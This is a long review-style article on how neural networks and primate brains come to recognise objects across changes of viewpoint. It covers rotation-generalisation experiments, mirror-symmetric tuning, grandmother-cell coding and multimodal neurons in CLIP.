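The researchers built separate datasets from aircraft, cars and Shepard-Metzler figures. The aircraft and cars came from ShapeNet, a database of 3D models. Shepard-Metzler figures are chains of cubes with right-angled bends, named after two psychologists who used them in 1971 to study how people imagine objects rotating. Aircraft and cars are symmetrical, so some of their views look alike. The team added the block figures because they are highly asymmetric.

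Each dataset has 200,000 images, 4,000 of each of 50 objects, with fixed lighting and the object in the centre. The network has to name the individual object, such as a Boeing 777, so guessing gives 2% accuracy. Between 10 and 40 of the objects appear in training in all orientations. The rest, the partly seen objects, turn freely around one axis but by no more than about 6 or 14 degrees either way around the other two. This range covers less than 1% of all orientations. In one version, the partly seen aircraft roll around their long axis, so the training images show their top, sides and underside but never the nose or tail pointing at the camera.

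As in Madan and colleagues' experiment, the total number of training images stayed the same. The team ran each experiment five times, with a different set of fully seen objects each time.

The full set of experiments used ResNet-18, and three other networks were used to check the results: DenseNet121, which is also convolutional; ViT-Base, a vision transformer; and CORnet-S, a convolutional network modelled on the brain, with recurrence in its later layers. On new images of the combinations of aircraft and orientation in the training set, accuracy settled at 100%.

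### A gain mostly from in-plane rotations

Average accuracy on the unseen orientations rose as the number of fully seen objects increased from 10 to 40, for every kind of object and every restricted range, but accuracy differed sharply between orientations. Cooper and colleagues divided the space of orientations into small cells and plotted the accuracy in each. For the rolling aircraft, the accurate cells were mainly in-plane rotations of the trained views, and they formed a figure eight around two holes where accuracy was low. When the researchers instead trained the network on partly seen aircraft viewed only from the front, an orientation inside one of the holes, the pattern reversed.

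They call the two groups of orientations generalizable and non-generalizable. Accuracy was always well above chance for the generalizable orientations and at or below chance for the non-generalizable ones. The non-generalizable orientations mostly involve larger turns in depth, which hide some parts of the aircraft and foreshorten the rest.

People seem to be no slower at matching objects rotated in depth than objects rotated in the picture plane. In the 1971 experiment, as Khazoum, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) recount in *A Deep Learning Model of Mental Rotation Informed by Interactive VR Experiments*, the time people took to match two block figures grew in proportion to the angle between them, and rotation in depth took no longer.

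Two features of the design complicate the result. The first allows a shortcut like the one Zaidi and colleagues found with blurred faces. In training, only fully seen aircraft point at the camera, so a network can learn to rule out the partly seen aircraft whenever it receives that view. This would explain accuracy below chance. Comparing only the output units for the partly seen objects would show how much of the failure comes from this shortcut.

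The number of partly seen objects also falls from 40 to 10 as the number of fully seen ones rises. This complicates the results most when the two groups come from different categories, such as fully seen aircraft and partly seen block figures. A network that could tell only that an image showed a block figure would guess which one correctly 1 time in 40 when there were 40 of them, and 1 time in 10 when there were 10. Some of the improvement in those experiments may therefore have nothing to do with view tolerance.

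Rotating all the training images by random angles in the picture plane put the generalizable orientations into the training set for every object, and accuracy on those orientations became high. In practice, then, rotating the images has the same effect as collecting more objects seen from all sides. Pretraining the network on ImageNet barely changed the pattern of results.

### Predicting which orientations will work

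Cooper and colleagues wrote down a model that predicts accuracy at each orientation from how that orientation relates to the trained ones. Any rotation from one orientation to another is a turn by some angle φ, up to 180 degrees, around some axis e. With c as the direction in which the camera points, the first two parts of the model are

small rotation: A = highest value of 1 − φ/180°

in-plane rotation: E = highest value of |c · e|.

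The maximum is over all trained orientations. A is 1 if the new orientation matches a trained one. E is 1 if rotating the image of a trained view by any angle produces the new view, and 0 if the rotation axis is perpendicular to the camera's direction.

The third part concerns silhouettes. An aircraft has much the same outline from above and below, so the researchers flip the trained orientations by 180 degrees to get views with matching outlines, then calculate A and E again from those. For example, if the only trained view of an aircraft is from directly above, the flipped view is from directly below.

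| New view | A | E |
|---|---|---|
| Nose tipped 18 degrees towards the camera | 0.9 | 0 |
| Picture turned by 180 degrees | 0 | 1 |
| Nose pointing straight at the camera | 0.5 | 0 |
| From directly below | 0 | 0 |

The first two parts of the model assign the view from below a probability of zero, but its silhouette score for small rotations is 1.

The model passes each of the four scores through an S-shaped curve and adds the results. Each curve has three constants, fitted to maximize the correlation between the model's prediction and the network's accuracy. With 40 fully seen objects, the correlation was above 0.8 for every kind of object and every restricted range, including in the experiments that mixed categories. The model therefore accounts for at least 64% of the variation in accuracy between orientations. Fitting twelve constants to the data raises the correlation a little, but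 a model that only marked the trained orientations had a very low correlation.

The correlation would be just as high if every accuracy were halved, so it doesn't show that the networks recognise objects well in the orientations where the model predicts success.

In-plane rotation was the best single predictor of accuracy for aircraft and cars, while small rotation was the best for the block figures. Silhouettes mattered in special cases, such as aircraft trained from the front and tested from behind, but added little overall. As the number of objects seen from all sides in training grew, the in-plane score predicted accuracy better and the small-rotation score predicted it worse. With few such objects, the networks mostly recognise near-copies of trained views, and they develop tolerance to in-plane rotation as they see more.

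### How tolerance might pass between objects

Cooper and colleagues recorded the units in the last hidden layer to find out what changes inside the networks. They divided each unit's activations by its maximum and averaged them for each object over three sets of orientations: the restricted range, the generalizable orientations and the non-generalizable ones. They then compared the restricted-range average with each of the other two, using the invariance formula that Zaidi and colleagues applied to an image and its transformed copy. A unit that averages 0.8 for an object in one set and 0.4 in the other scores 0.67. Unlike Madan and colleagues' specialization score, this score does not measure selectivity, so a unit that responded equally to all 50 aircraft in every orientation would score 1.

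For partly seen objects, networks with higher invariance were also more accurate, and invariance was higher for the generalizable orientations than for the others. Some of this agreement is to be expected, because the researchers used their model of accuracy to sort the orientations into the two groups, and the network computes its answer from the units in a single weighted-sum step.

The fully seen objects provide better evidence because the networks recognised them almost perfectly in all orientations. Invariance for these objects was still higher in the generalizable orientations than in the non-generalizable ones, so recognition errors alone cannot explain the difference.

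The invariance scores for fully seen and partly seen objects were closely related, differing by no more than about 0.1 in most experiments. Cooper and colleagues infer that the tolerance spreads from the fully seen objects to the partly seen ones. Suppose many of the fully seen aircraft have engines at the tail, and a unit learns to respond to tail engines in any orientation. The unit will then respond to a partly seen aircraft with tail engines both in its trained views and when it first appears upside down, because the unit learned to respond to upside-down tail engines from the other aircraft.

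This mechanism requires units that respond to several objects. A grandmother cell for the partly seen aircraft could not learn from the other aircraft what its own looks like upside down, because by definition it does not respond to them. It could only get its tolerance to orientation from shared units in the layer below, as the units in the output layer do. Parde and colleagues proposed the same arrangement for familiar faces.

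### What remains hypothesis

The invariance score probably understates the difference between the two groups of orientations. To exclude inactive units, Cooper and colleagues count a unit's response to an object only if both averages reach a threshold, the 95th percentile of all activity. This rule leaves out a unit that responds strongly in the restricted range and not at all elsewhere, although such a unit should score 0. Zaidi and colleagues, by contrast, kept an image if either version of it activated the unit.

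A bigger gap is that nobody counted how many objects each unit responds to. Cooper and colleagues show several randomly chosen units, each with the fully seen aircraft and the partly seen aircraft that activate it most. The two aircraft often look alike, and the unit tends to tolerate the same orientations for both. These examples illustrate the proposal, but the close match between invariance scores comes from averages over whole networks. That match would also appear if training made all the units more tolerant of in-plane rotation, whatever they respond to.

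The experiments with mixed categories suggest that something this general may be involved. Training on more aircraft seen from all sides also improved recognition of partly seen block figures, even though aircraft and chains of cubes share few parts. If the tolerance came from shared features, they must have been simple ones such as edges and corners. One test would be to remove every fully seen aircraft with tail engines from the training set. If the proposal is correct, recognition of a partly seen aircraft with tail engines should then suffer more than recognition of the other partly seen aircraft. Another test would be to silence the units that respond to tail engines, but Cooper and colleagues did not silence any units.

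Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, doubt that ordinary networks transfer tolerance between classes at all. They trained networks on handwritten digits rotated to eight angles, leaving out the upright images of only one digit. A fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer all did much worse on the missing images than on ordinary test images. Adding more angles helped, but training for more than 1,000 epochs did not.

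Their explanation is that the networks succeed only when a view missing from training is close enough to the training views of the same object, and when different classes are far enough apart. They derive this condition for infinitely wide networks, which are easier to analyse, and find that it predicts the behaviour of ordinary ones. On this account, a network never learns the general rule that rotating a digit leaves its identity unchanged.

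This is hard to reconcile with Cooper and colleagues' result, because a large rotation in the picture plane produces an image very different from any the network has seen of that aircraft. The architecture may explain part of the difference. In Perin and Deny's analysis, convolutional networks that average each filter's output over the whole image made remarkably small errors on rotated digits. They suggest that such networks detect local structure that survives the rotation. ResNet-18 has this averaging step, unlike the AlexNet in which Zaidi and colleagues found very little transfer for rotated faces. But Cooper and colleagues found the same pattern in a vision transformer, so averaging cannot be the whole explanation.

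It is also unclear why the tolerance stops at in-plane rotations. Cooper and colleagues speculate that this is because an object turning in depth hides parts of itself (self-occlusion). They cite Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues (2024), who found in *Not all Views are Created Equal* that every large pretrained vision model they studied gave unstable results at some viewpoints. *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (2025) reports that the task gets harder with more occlusion and larger angles. Both findings fit the speculation, but neither study tested whether occlusion stops tolerance from transferring from one object to another.

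### Unusual poses and newer models

Cooper and colleagues used fairly small networks trained on 50 objects. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) tested whether larger models, which have seen far more objects from far more sides, still fail. They rendered 51 everyday objects upright and rotated, without a background, and asked people and models to choose between two names for each image, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

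| Viewer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

If the vision networks guessed whenever they failed to recognise an object, an accuracy of 67.1% would mean that they recognised only about a third of the rotated objects. However, the selection of images made the test harder for them. Another network, EfficientNet, had misclassified nearly half of the rotated images, and for those images the wrong option was EfficientNet's incorrect label. On the rotated images that EfficientNet had classified correctly, the five networks averaged 80.0%, still far below people's accuracy.

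People who saw an image for only 40 milliseconds did about as badly as the networks but made different mistakes. The networks tended to rely on details and miss the overall structure, for example mistaking a stretcher's legs for matchsticks. Ollikka and colleagues noticed that many of the images people got wrong at this speed showed a long object with one end pointing at the viewer, like the views in the two dark holes of the aircraft experiment.

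Gemini's result shows that a model can name rotated objects almost as well as people. The reason is less clear, but its training data may have included more rotated objects, or even these 3D models, which were available online. The test measured only how well it named categories, so it does not show that Gemini could tell one aircraft from another in a new orientation.

More recent vision-language models still have trouble with rotation when the task requires more than naming the object. In *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026), nine open models averaged 84.2% accuracy at telling whether an object had rotated. They scored 37.1% when judging whether it had turned by more or less than 90 degrees, compared with 33.3% for guessing and 93.3% for people. Proprietary models did better but followed the same pattern. *4MT-VLM* (2026) tested whether models could match a whole scene after the viewpoint changed.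 GPT-5.6 Luna was right every time when the viewpoint stayed the same, but only 35% of the time when it shifted by 45 degrees, compared with 90% for people. Neither test measures recognition of an object's identity, so a model could fail both and still name a rotated aircraft correctly.

*Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa, 2026) came closer to testing identity. Each trial shows two images of one object from different viewpoints and one image of a different object, and the task is to find the odd one out. The objects include chairs, tables and nameless abstract shapes. On a scale where 0% is chance and 100% is perfect, people scored 78.9%. DINOv2-Large, a large model trained on single images, scored 28.5%. VGGT, a transformer trained to estimate depth and camera positions from several images of the same scene, scored 83.0% without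 any training on the task.

VGGT receives two images at once and estimates how well points in one correspond to points in the other. To pick the odd one out, Bonnen and colleagues chose the object whose pairings gave the lowest confidence. A model can do this without any stored code for the object, localist or distributed, because it only has to compare the images it is given.

DINOv2's low score doesn't mean that its activations lack the necessary information. VGGT uses DINOv2 as its first stage, so all its information about the images passes through those activations. Bonnen and colleagues scored DINOv2 by picking the image whose activations were least similar to those of the other two. This simple comparison missed information about shape that VGGT's later layers could extract.

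## How units come to tolerate changes of view

Cooper and colleagues' proposal explains how tolerance of rotation might pass from one aircraft to another through shared features, but not how a unit first acquires that tolerance. In the classical account, the unit combines several others that each respond to one view. In the toy layer, unit B responds strongly to the kettle only from the front. Suppose three more units respond just as strongly to the kettle from the left, the back and the right, and to nothing else. A unit in the next layer that adds up all four will give 9 for the kettle from every side and at most 1 for the mug or the shoe. This unit is a grandmother cell for the kettle, although none of its inputs tolerates rotation.

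### Adding up view-tuned units

Poggio and Edelman built a network on this principle in 1990. As Poggio and Hurlbert (1993), in *Observations on Cortical Mechanisms for Object Recognition and Learning*, describe it, each hidden unit stores one view of an object and responds according to how closely the image matches it:

response = exp(−d² / 2σ²).

Here d is the distance between the measurements of the image and those of the stored view, and σ sets how broadly the unit is tuned. The output is a weighted sum of these responses, with weights that the network learns from examples.

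Suppose the network stores six views of an object, 60 degrees apart, with one hidden unit for each view and equal weights. Each unit has Gaussian tuning with a width (σ) of 30 degrees. At a stored view, one unit responds with 1 and its two neighbours with 0.14 each, so the sum is 1.27. Halfway between two stored views, the two nearest units respond with 0.61 each, and the sum over all six units is 1.24. The output therefore hardly changes as the object turns, although each hidden unit's response varies between 1 and almost 0. With narrower tuning (σ = 15 degrees), the sum would fall to 0.27 between stored views, and the network would work more like a look-up table.

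Later models in the same tradition, such as HMAX, take the maximum of some inputs instead of their sum. In the example, the maximum is less constant than the sum, dropping from 1 to 0.61 between stored views, but it is also less likely to be high for the wrong object. An unrelated object that weakly matched all six views, at 0.21 each, would produce a sum of 1.26, as high as the right object's, but a maximum of only 0.21.

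Monkeys' behaviour fits such a scheme. Logothetis, Pauls and Poggio (1994), in *Viewer-Centered Object Recognition in Monkeys*, found that animals trained on three views of an object, spaced 120 degrees apart around one axis, could often recognise it from any direction around that axis.

If hidden layers worked like this, view-specific units should appear in earlier layers than view-tolerant ones. They should also be more numerous, because each object needs several of them.

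### Left and right profiles

In the macaque brain, face-selective neurons in the middle areas, ML and MF, respond to particular views of a head, while those in the most anterior area, AM, respond to a person from almost any view. In AL, which lies between them, a typical neuron responds similarly to the left and right profiles but differently to the front of the face. Pooling neighbouring views would not produce this pattern, because the two profiles are half a turn apart, with the front view between them.

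In *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks*, Farzmahdi, Zarco and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in AlexNet. They rendered 25 examples of each of nine categories: faces, cars, boats, chairs, airplanes, animals, tools, fruits and flowers. They showed each example from nine directions, from left profile to right profile in steps of 22.5 degrees, for a total of 2,025 images. They equalised brightness and contrast so that neither could explain the result.

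For each object and layer they calculated how different the layer's responses to every pair of views were, as 1 minus the correlation across units. This gives a 9 × 9 table D, in which D(j, k) is the difference between views j and k. Their index of mirror-symmetric tuning is

index = correlation between D(j, k) and D(j, 10 − k),

where view 10 − k is the mirror image of view k. They left out the frontal view, which is its own mirror image.

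Suppose the table covers only the two profiles and the two half-profiles, ordered from left to right. In a layer that responds alike to mirrored views, the differences between the left profile and the four views might be 0, 1, 1, 0. This row is the same when reversed, and if every row is, the index is 1. In a layer where the difference grows with the angle, the row would be 0, 1, 3, 4, which reverses to 4, 3, 1, 0, and the index for the whole table would be about −0.8. A layer whose responses did not depend on the view would have an index near 0, since only noise would be left to correlate.

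For faces, chairs, airplanes, tools and animals, the index was below 0.1 in AlexNet's convolutional layers and jumped above 0.6 in fc6, the first fully connected layer. Cars and boats scored highly from the first convolutional layer onwards. Their fronts and backs are roughly alike, so even a side view is nearly symmetrical. Fruits and flowers scored low in every layer because they have no clear plane of symmetry.

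The index compares views of one object at a time, so it measures a partial kind of view tolerance and does not measure whether a unit distinguishes one face from another. A unit that responded equally to all 25 faces in either profile and to none from the front would be perfectly mirror-symmetric. Madan and colleagues' invariance score could not have detected mirror symmetry, because their cars turned only from front to side.

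### From flipped responses to equal ones

Farzmahdi and colleagues explain the jump in two steps. The first is reflection equivariance, which means that flipping the image flips the layer's response. A convolutional filter produces a map with one activation for each position in the image. If f is the layer and g is a left-right flip, the layer is equivariant when

f(g(x)) = g(f(x)).

Invariance would instead require f(g(x)) = f(x), with no change in the response at all.

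The second step pools over positions, for example by averaging, which gives the same result for a map and its flipped copy. The table shows two invented filters, each with a five-position map. The first detects a nose in profile whichever way it points, and the second detects only noses that point left.

| Face | Either-way filter | Average | Left-only filter | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left profile | 0, 10, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 0, 10, 0, 0, 0 | 2 |
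| Front | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Right profile | 0, 0, 0, 10, 0 | 2 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

The either-way filter is equivariant, and its average over positions responds equally to both profiles, as a neuron in AL does. Pooling the left-only filter over positions does not produce this result, because that filter is not equivariant. A unit that added the left-only filter to a right-only one would also respond equally to both profiles, but this is the classical construction with two stored views.

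Experiments directly support both steps. Reflection equivariance rose through the convolutional layers of the trained AlexNet and was stronger for left-right flips than for upside-down flips or quarter turns. The mirror-symmetric tuning stayed very similar when the researchers replaced fc6 with a plain average over each filter's map, so the learned weights of fc6 are not essential to it.

They also traced the tuning to small features. For each of the 225 objects, they picked a unit with strongly mirror-symmetric tuning and estimated which pixels drove it. The tuning persisted in images containing only the most important pixels and disappeared in images without them. Scrambling the positions of the important patches made little difference in a further test on groups of such units. The units therefore seem to respond to the presence of parts such as a wheel or a nose, not to the overall layout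 of a car or face.

### Untrained networks and training without faces

In an AlexNet with random weights, the index stayed roughly constant from layer to layer, with no jump at fc6. However, Baek and colleagues had reported individual mirror-symmetric units in untrained networks. Farzmahdi and colleagues confirmed that some exist, but found that the original criterion accepted many units with lopsided tuning. Under a stricter criterion, the first fully connected layer had more than twice as many mirror-symmetric units after training as before.

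To find out which aspects of training matter, the researchers trained the same small architecture on four image sets and tested each network on the rendered objects. None of the sets had a face category.

| Training set | Label of a mirrored image | Mirror-symmetric tuning for faces |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | same | considerable |
| House-number digits | mirrored digits mostly absent | very low |
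| Digits, half of them flipped | same | about as in CIFAR-10 |
| Digits, half of them flipped | a separate class | low |

The last two rows are the best control, because the images are identical and only the labels differ. A network trained to give a 7 and a mirrored 7 the same label becomes mirror-symmetric even for faces, while one trained to give them different labels does not. Because a 7 is not symmetrical, this result also refines the explanation by Farzmahdi and colleagues, which emphasises learning to recognise symmetrical objects. The training task must favour ignoring the difference between left and right, and symmetrical objects are the usual reason it does.

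Mirror-symmetric tuning appeared in every convolutional network tested, including VGG-Face and ResNet-50, and always peaked at a fully connected or average-pooling layer. A vision transformer did not show it. This fits an explanation based on pooling convolutional maps, but it also means that a network can recognise objects from many sides without a mirror-symmetric stage. Earlier models had already gone straight from view-specific to view-tolerant units.

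### A rival account from rotating faces

In *View-tolerant face recognition and Hebbian learning imply mirror-symmetric neural tuning*, Leibo, Liao and colleagues (2016) derive the same tuning from a different source. Their model represents a new face by its resemblance to each of a set of familiar faces. For each familiar face, several units compare the image with different views of that face, and an output unit pools their responses. When the new face turns, a different view gives the best match, but the pooled response stays about the same.

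Storing separate views is biologically implausible, so the researchers let the units learn while a familiar face turns from one profile to the other. They use Oja's rule,

change in weights = α (xy − y²w),

where x is the input, y the unit's response, w its weights and α the learning rate. The first term strengthens connections from inputs that are active when the unit is, and the second stops the weights from growing without limit. Units that learn this way, with some competition between them, end up with the principal components of the images they have seen.

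Symmetry then follows from the training images. Because a face is nearly symmetrical, the sequence contains the mirror image of every view. Flipping all the images leaves the set unchanged, so flipping a component must give a component with the same variance. If no two components share the same variance, the flipped one must be the original or its negative. A unit therefore responds to the two profiles either equally or with opposite signs, such as 3 and −3, which both become 9 when squared. The model squares the responses before pooling them, so all its intermediate units are mirror-symmetric, as in AL, and its output units tolerate rotation, as in AM.

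Leibo and colleagues tested the model on 40 rendered heads. They used 20 as familiar faces, and the model had to judge whether pairs of images of the other 20 showed the same person. With enough components, it did as well as a version that stored every view, although both got worse as the range of angles widened. Many other learning rules would also produce tolerant output units, but when the researchers tried one that extracts statistically independent components, the intermediate units were not mirror-symmetric.

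This account has the advantage of a proof, whereas Farzmahdi and colleagues have only simulations, but it requires a particular learning rule, a squaring step and faces that turn in the middle of the image. Farzmahdi and colleagues found that the model is symmetrical only about the image's centre line, while trained convolutional networks are mirror-symmetric for objects anywhere in the image. Neurons in AL also tolerate changes of position, which favours their newer account. Finding mirror-symmetric neurons for objects other than faces in neighbouring parts of the monkey's brain, as they predict, would also support it.

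### VisNet3 and the order of images

Neither the CIFAR-10 network nor Leibo and colleagues' model explains how a brain could discover which views belong together without labels or a separate group of units for each familiar face. Zhang, Rolls and Feng (2026), in *Invariant visual object and face learning in the ventral cortical visual pathway*, use time for this. People usually look at one object for a while before turning to another, so images that follow each other closely tend to show the same thing. Their model, VisNet3, has four layers in which units compete, so that only the most strongly activated ones fire for any image. From the second layer on, each unit keeps a fading record, or trace, of its recent activity:

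trace(t) = (1 − η) × activation(t) + η × trace(t − 1)

change in weight = α × trace(t − 1) × (input − weight).

The constant η is typically 0.8, and α is again the learning rate.

Suppose a unit with no earlier activity responds with 1 to the front of a mug. Its trace becomes 0.2. The side of the mug appears next and activates an input whose weight is 0.1. That weight grows by α × 0.2 × 0.9, or 0.18α, even if the unit does not respond to the side. After many repetitions, the unit will respond to the side too. Weights from inactive inputs shrink at the same time, which reduces the unit's response to other objects. This works even if the front and side share no features, which was the difficulty with a localist unit for a car. Capping the weights helped VisNet3, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that the cap helps because it lets a unit learn two completely different patterns.

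The network was trained on greyscale photographs of up to 800 objects from the Amsterdam Library of Object Images, each taken from nine directions 40 degrees apart. All nine views of one object were presented in random order before those of the next. The test used the same nine views, so the result shows that the network can learn to group views it was trained on, but not that it can recognise an object from a new side. The car and aircraft experiments tested that ability.

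The main score is calculated from the correlations between the last layer's responses to different images:

object selectivity = W / (W₁ + B).

W is the sum of the correlations between views of the same object, and W₁ is what W would be if those views all gave identical responses. B is the sum of the correlations between views of different objects. A small network with 1,024 units per layer scored 0.98 on nine objects and averaged 0.92 over 20 runs. A larger network with 65,536 units per layer scored 0.85 on 100 objects. After training on 800 objects, the larger network scored 0.50 on the first 100.

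A score of 0.50 may be better than it looks. A set of 100 objects has about 99 times as many pairs of views from different objects as from the same object. If the views of each object matched perfectly, an average correlation of only 0.01 between different objects would therefore produce that score. But the same score could mean that different objects do not overlap at all and the views of each object correlate at only 0.5.

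This score is for a whole layer, and Zhang and colleagues describe single units only in words. They write that one set of neurons responds to every view of an object and to no view of any other, which would make each neuron in the set a grandmother cell. But they also call the code sparse and distributed, and say that the learning rule makes neurons selective for "only one or a few objects". Both descriptions could be accurate for networks of different sizes. In the large network, each image activates about 0.25% of the units in a layer. If the same units respond to every view of an object, the average unit responds to 0.25 objects out of 100, so many active units could respond to only one object. With 800 objects the average is two, so most active units could not be that selective.

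### Does information grow with the number of cells?

In 1998, Rolls and a colleague looked for view-tolerant neurons in the inferior temporal cortex of two macaques. They left ten plastic objects in the monkeys' home cages for several weeks, then recorded from neurons while showing four views of each object. Of the 153 visual neurons they could test extensively, 21 responded to all the views of one or more objects. Another 75 responded to particular views or features, and the remaining 57 responded more strongly to faces. This agrees with the prediction that view-specific units should outnumber tolerant ones. The researchers also tested four of the tolerant neurons with objects the monkeys had never handled. The responses to these objects varied more with view, which suggests that the tolerance came from experience.

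To find out what kind of code these neurons formed, the researchers measured how many bits of information a response on one trial gave about which object the monkey was seeing, regardless of the view. One bit halves the number of possibilities, and identifying one of ten objects takes 3.3 bits. In a distributed code, each additional cell can contribute independent information, so the number of bits grows in proportion to the number of cells, whereas each new grandmother cell adds only one more object.

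The information did grow roughly in proportion, reaching about 1.6 bits with 14 cells in one monkey and with seven in the other. The researchers took this as evidence for a distributed code. But ten objects are too few for the test to work. With k perfect grandmother cells, each for a different one of the ten, the information is

log₂10 − ((10 − k) / 10) × log₂(10 − k).

That is 0.47 bits for one cell, 0.92 for two, 1.36 for three and 1.77 for four, which is also nearly linear. With 1,000 objects the two codes would be easy to tell apart, because ten grandmother cells would provide 0.11 bits, while ten cells that each responded to a different half of the objects could provide almost ten bits.

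The responses of the individual neurons are better evidence. Some neurons responded to several objects, or to some views of other objects. The researchers measured this on a scale from 0.1, for a cell that responds to only one of the ten objects, to 1, for a cell that responds equally to all ten. The average was 0.60 after they subtracted each cell's background firing. These neurons tolerated changes of view, and most were far from exclusive to one object.

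Pooling can easily produce such cells. Suppose the unit that adds up four views of the kettle also receives input from four units that each respond with 9 to one view of the mug and to nothing else. It will then respond with 9 or 10 to both objects from every side and with at most 1 to the shoe. It is as view-tolerant as a grandmother cell, but it cannot tell the mug from the kettle. Poggio and Hurlbert allow for hidden units tuned to views of several faces, and Leibo and colleagues say that each output unit in their model may stand for one face or for a set of them. VisNet3's rule would also link two objects if one regularly followed the other. Summing, taking the maximum and keeping a trace all make a unit tolerant of the differences among its inputs, so the unit is specific to one object only if all its inputs are specific to that object.

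## Person neurons in CLIP and features found by sparse autoencoders

A unit that pools many inputs can combine more than different views of one object. For example, it might respond to a photograph of a person, a drawing of them and their written name. Researchers found such units in CLIP, a vision model that OpenAI released in 2021 and trained on captions instead of category labels.

CLIP has two networks, one that turns an image into a list of numbers and one that turns a caption into a list of the same length. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) explain in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* that training adjusts both networks together so that an image and its own caption get a high cosine similarity, the measure that Parde and colleagues used to match faces. CLIP can then classify a photograph by encoding a phrase such as "A photo of a dog" for each candidate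 category and picking the phrase most similar to the image.

CLIP's vision network therefore has no output unit for any person or object. The small networks that Gale and colleagues trained on strings of ones and zeros developed almost no localist hidden units when each category had its own output unit. By that reasoning, CLIP is more likely than AlexNet to have localist hidden units.

### The Trump unit

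In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) examined the last convolutional layer of the vision network in four CLIP models. For each unit, they looked at synthesised images, the photographs that activated it most, and the English words that activated it most when shown as pictures of text. One unit responds to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, comics and drawings of him, and the written word "spider". It resembles the human neuron that responded to Halle Berry's face and written name, although the CLIP unit also responds to real spiders.

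The best-documented unit is the one for Donald Trump, the only person for whom the team found a unit in every CLIP model. They collected about 650 images that activated it to different degrees and labelled them by hand. Over 90% of the images that drove the unit more than 30 standard deviations above zero were related to Trump. These included caricatures, effigies and political symbols such as "Make America Great Again" hats. The unit responds more weakly to Mike Pence and Steve Bannon, while rainbow flags and photographs of Martin Luther King Jr. push its activation below zero.

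Like the 0.98 for AlexNet's butterfly unit, the 90% is a precision, so it doesn't measure how many photographs of Trump fall below the threshold. The category "related to Trump" is also broader than Trump himself, since an object such as a hat counts. When the team compared the unit's responses to photographs of public figures giving speeches, Trump's photographs activated it most, but the comparison included only 11 people.

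Goh and colleagues decline to call CLIP's person neurons grandmother cells because they respond to so many associated things. The Trump neuron also seems to fail Bowers's more lenient definition, because Goh and colleagues say its weaker response to Pence helps represent Pence. They did not silence the neuron to test this.

Most of the people CLIP recognises have no unit of their own. For example, the team found no unit for Jennifer Aniston, only one for the television series *Friends* that responds to her. According to OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, which announced the study, CLIP can often tell that a photograph was taken in San Francisco. The researchers could not find a San Francisco unit and suspected that the information lies along a direction that combines several units.

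In a random sample of 50 units, Goh and colleagues judged 76% to be interpretable. Another 18% were polysemantic, responding to several unrelated things, and the team could not interpret the remaining 6%. Their ImageNet classifier, which used only about three units per category, had the right category among its top five predictions 56.4% of the time. This suggests a sparse code, but not a localist one, because the same bird units count as evidence for bald eagles, magpies and jays.

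### Formats and viewpoints

Responding to a person's photograph, drawing and written name shows tolerance of changes in medium, which differs from tolerance of viewpoint because a written name has no side view. A unit could respond to a person's name, caricature and frontal photograph and still stop responding when the head turns, just as unit B in the toy layer stops responding to the kettle. Another unit could respond to the face from every angle but not to the name.

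Goh and colleagues searched for photographs of each of the 11 public figures "giving a speech at a microphone" and discarded those without a clear view of the face. They did not record head angles, so responses to these images do not establish whether person neurons respond to the same person across viewpoints.

CLIP's training gives a reason to expect some view tolerance. A caption usually names the person whether the photograph shows the front or the side of the head, so matching images to captions rewards the network for treating the two views alike. Similarly, giving a 7 and a mirrored 7 the same label trained a network to respond equally to both.

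View tolerance is harder to measure in CLIP than in a face network because CLIP's person units can also respond to context. If the Trump unit still responded to an image of him from behind, it might be responding to a red hat. A fair test would show the same face at known angles, without clothing, text or a familiar setting.

### What one unit adds to the output

Goh and colleagues mostly studied what activates a unit. Gandelsman and colleagues measured what a unit contributes to CLIP's output, using versions of CLIP whose vision network is a transformer. Such a network has a list of numbers for each image patch, plus one extra list, the class token, which becomes the description of the whole image. The units in a layer add to these lists, and later attention heads, which copy information between lists, carry the units' contributions to the class token.

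Ablation works poorly here because many units carry the same information. The researchers therefore calculated only the contribution that travels from a unit through later attention heads to the output, which they call its second-order effect:

effect = sum over later heads of (activation × attention, summed over patches) × (fixed direction for that unit and head).

In a 12-layer CLIP tested on ImageNet, replacing the outputs of all the units in layer 9 with their averages still left accuracy at 52.3%, because later layers partly compensated. Replacing only the second-order effects with their averages gave an accuracy of 29.6%.

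A single unit's effect matters for only about 2% of images. Replacing it with its average for the other 98% caused little loss of accuracy, whereas replacing it for that 2% caused a significant drop. Even 2% is a lot for a unit that is supposed to represent one thing, because it is as many images as 20 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories contain.

Each unit's effect also lies close to a single direction in the space that images and captions share. Gandelsman and colleagues could therefore describe a unit with a small set of texts whose directions add up to the unit's. The first few texts for one unit include descriptions of a stretch limousine and a pinstriped suit, and the words "yacht" and "cirrus". The images on which the unit has the largest effect show both cars and boats.

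Rebuilding each unit's direction well enough to approach the original accuracy took 128 texts, but the number of texts doesn't measure how many concepts a unit represents. Many of the texts overlap in meaning, and with enough texts one can approximate any direction in the space.

The best evidence that these mixtures matter comes from images designed to exploit them. The researchers found words that shared units with an incorrect category, then had an image generator add the things those words named to pictures of the correct category. CLIP chose "deer" over "dog" for an average of 22.7 out of 100 dog pictures made this way, compared with 0.3 when the words came from random units. For four other pairs of categories, the method caused errors on only 5 to 8 pictures in 100, which was still more than words from random units caused.

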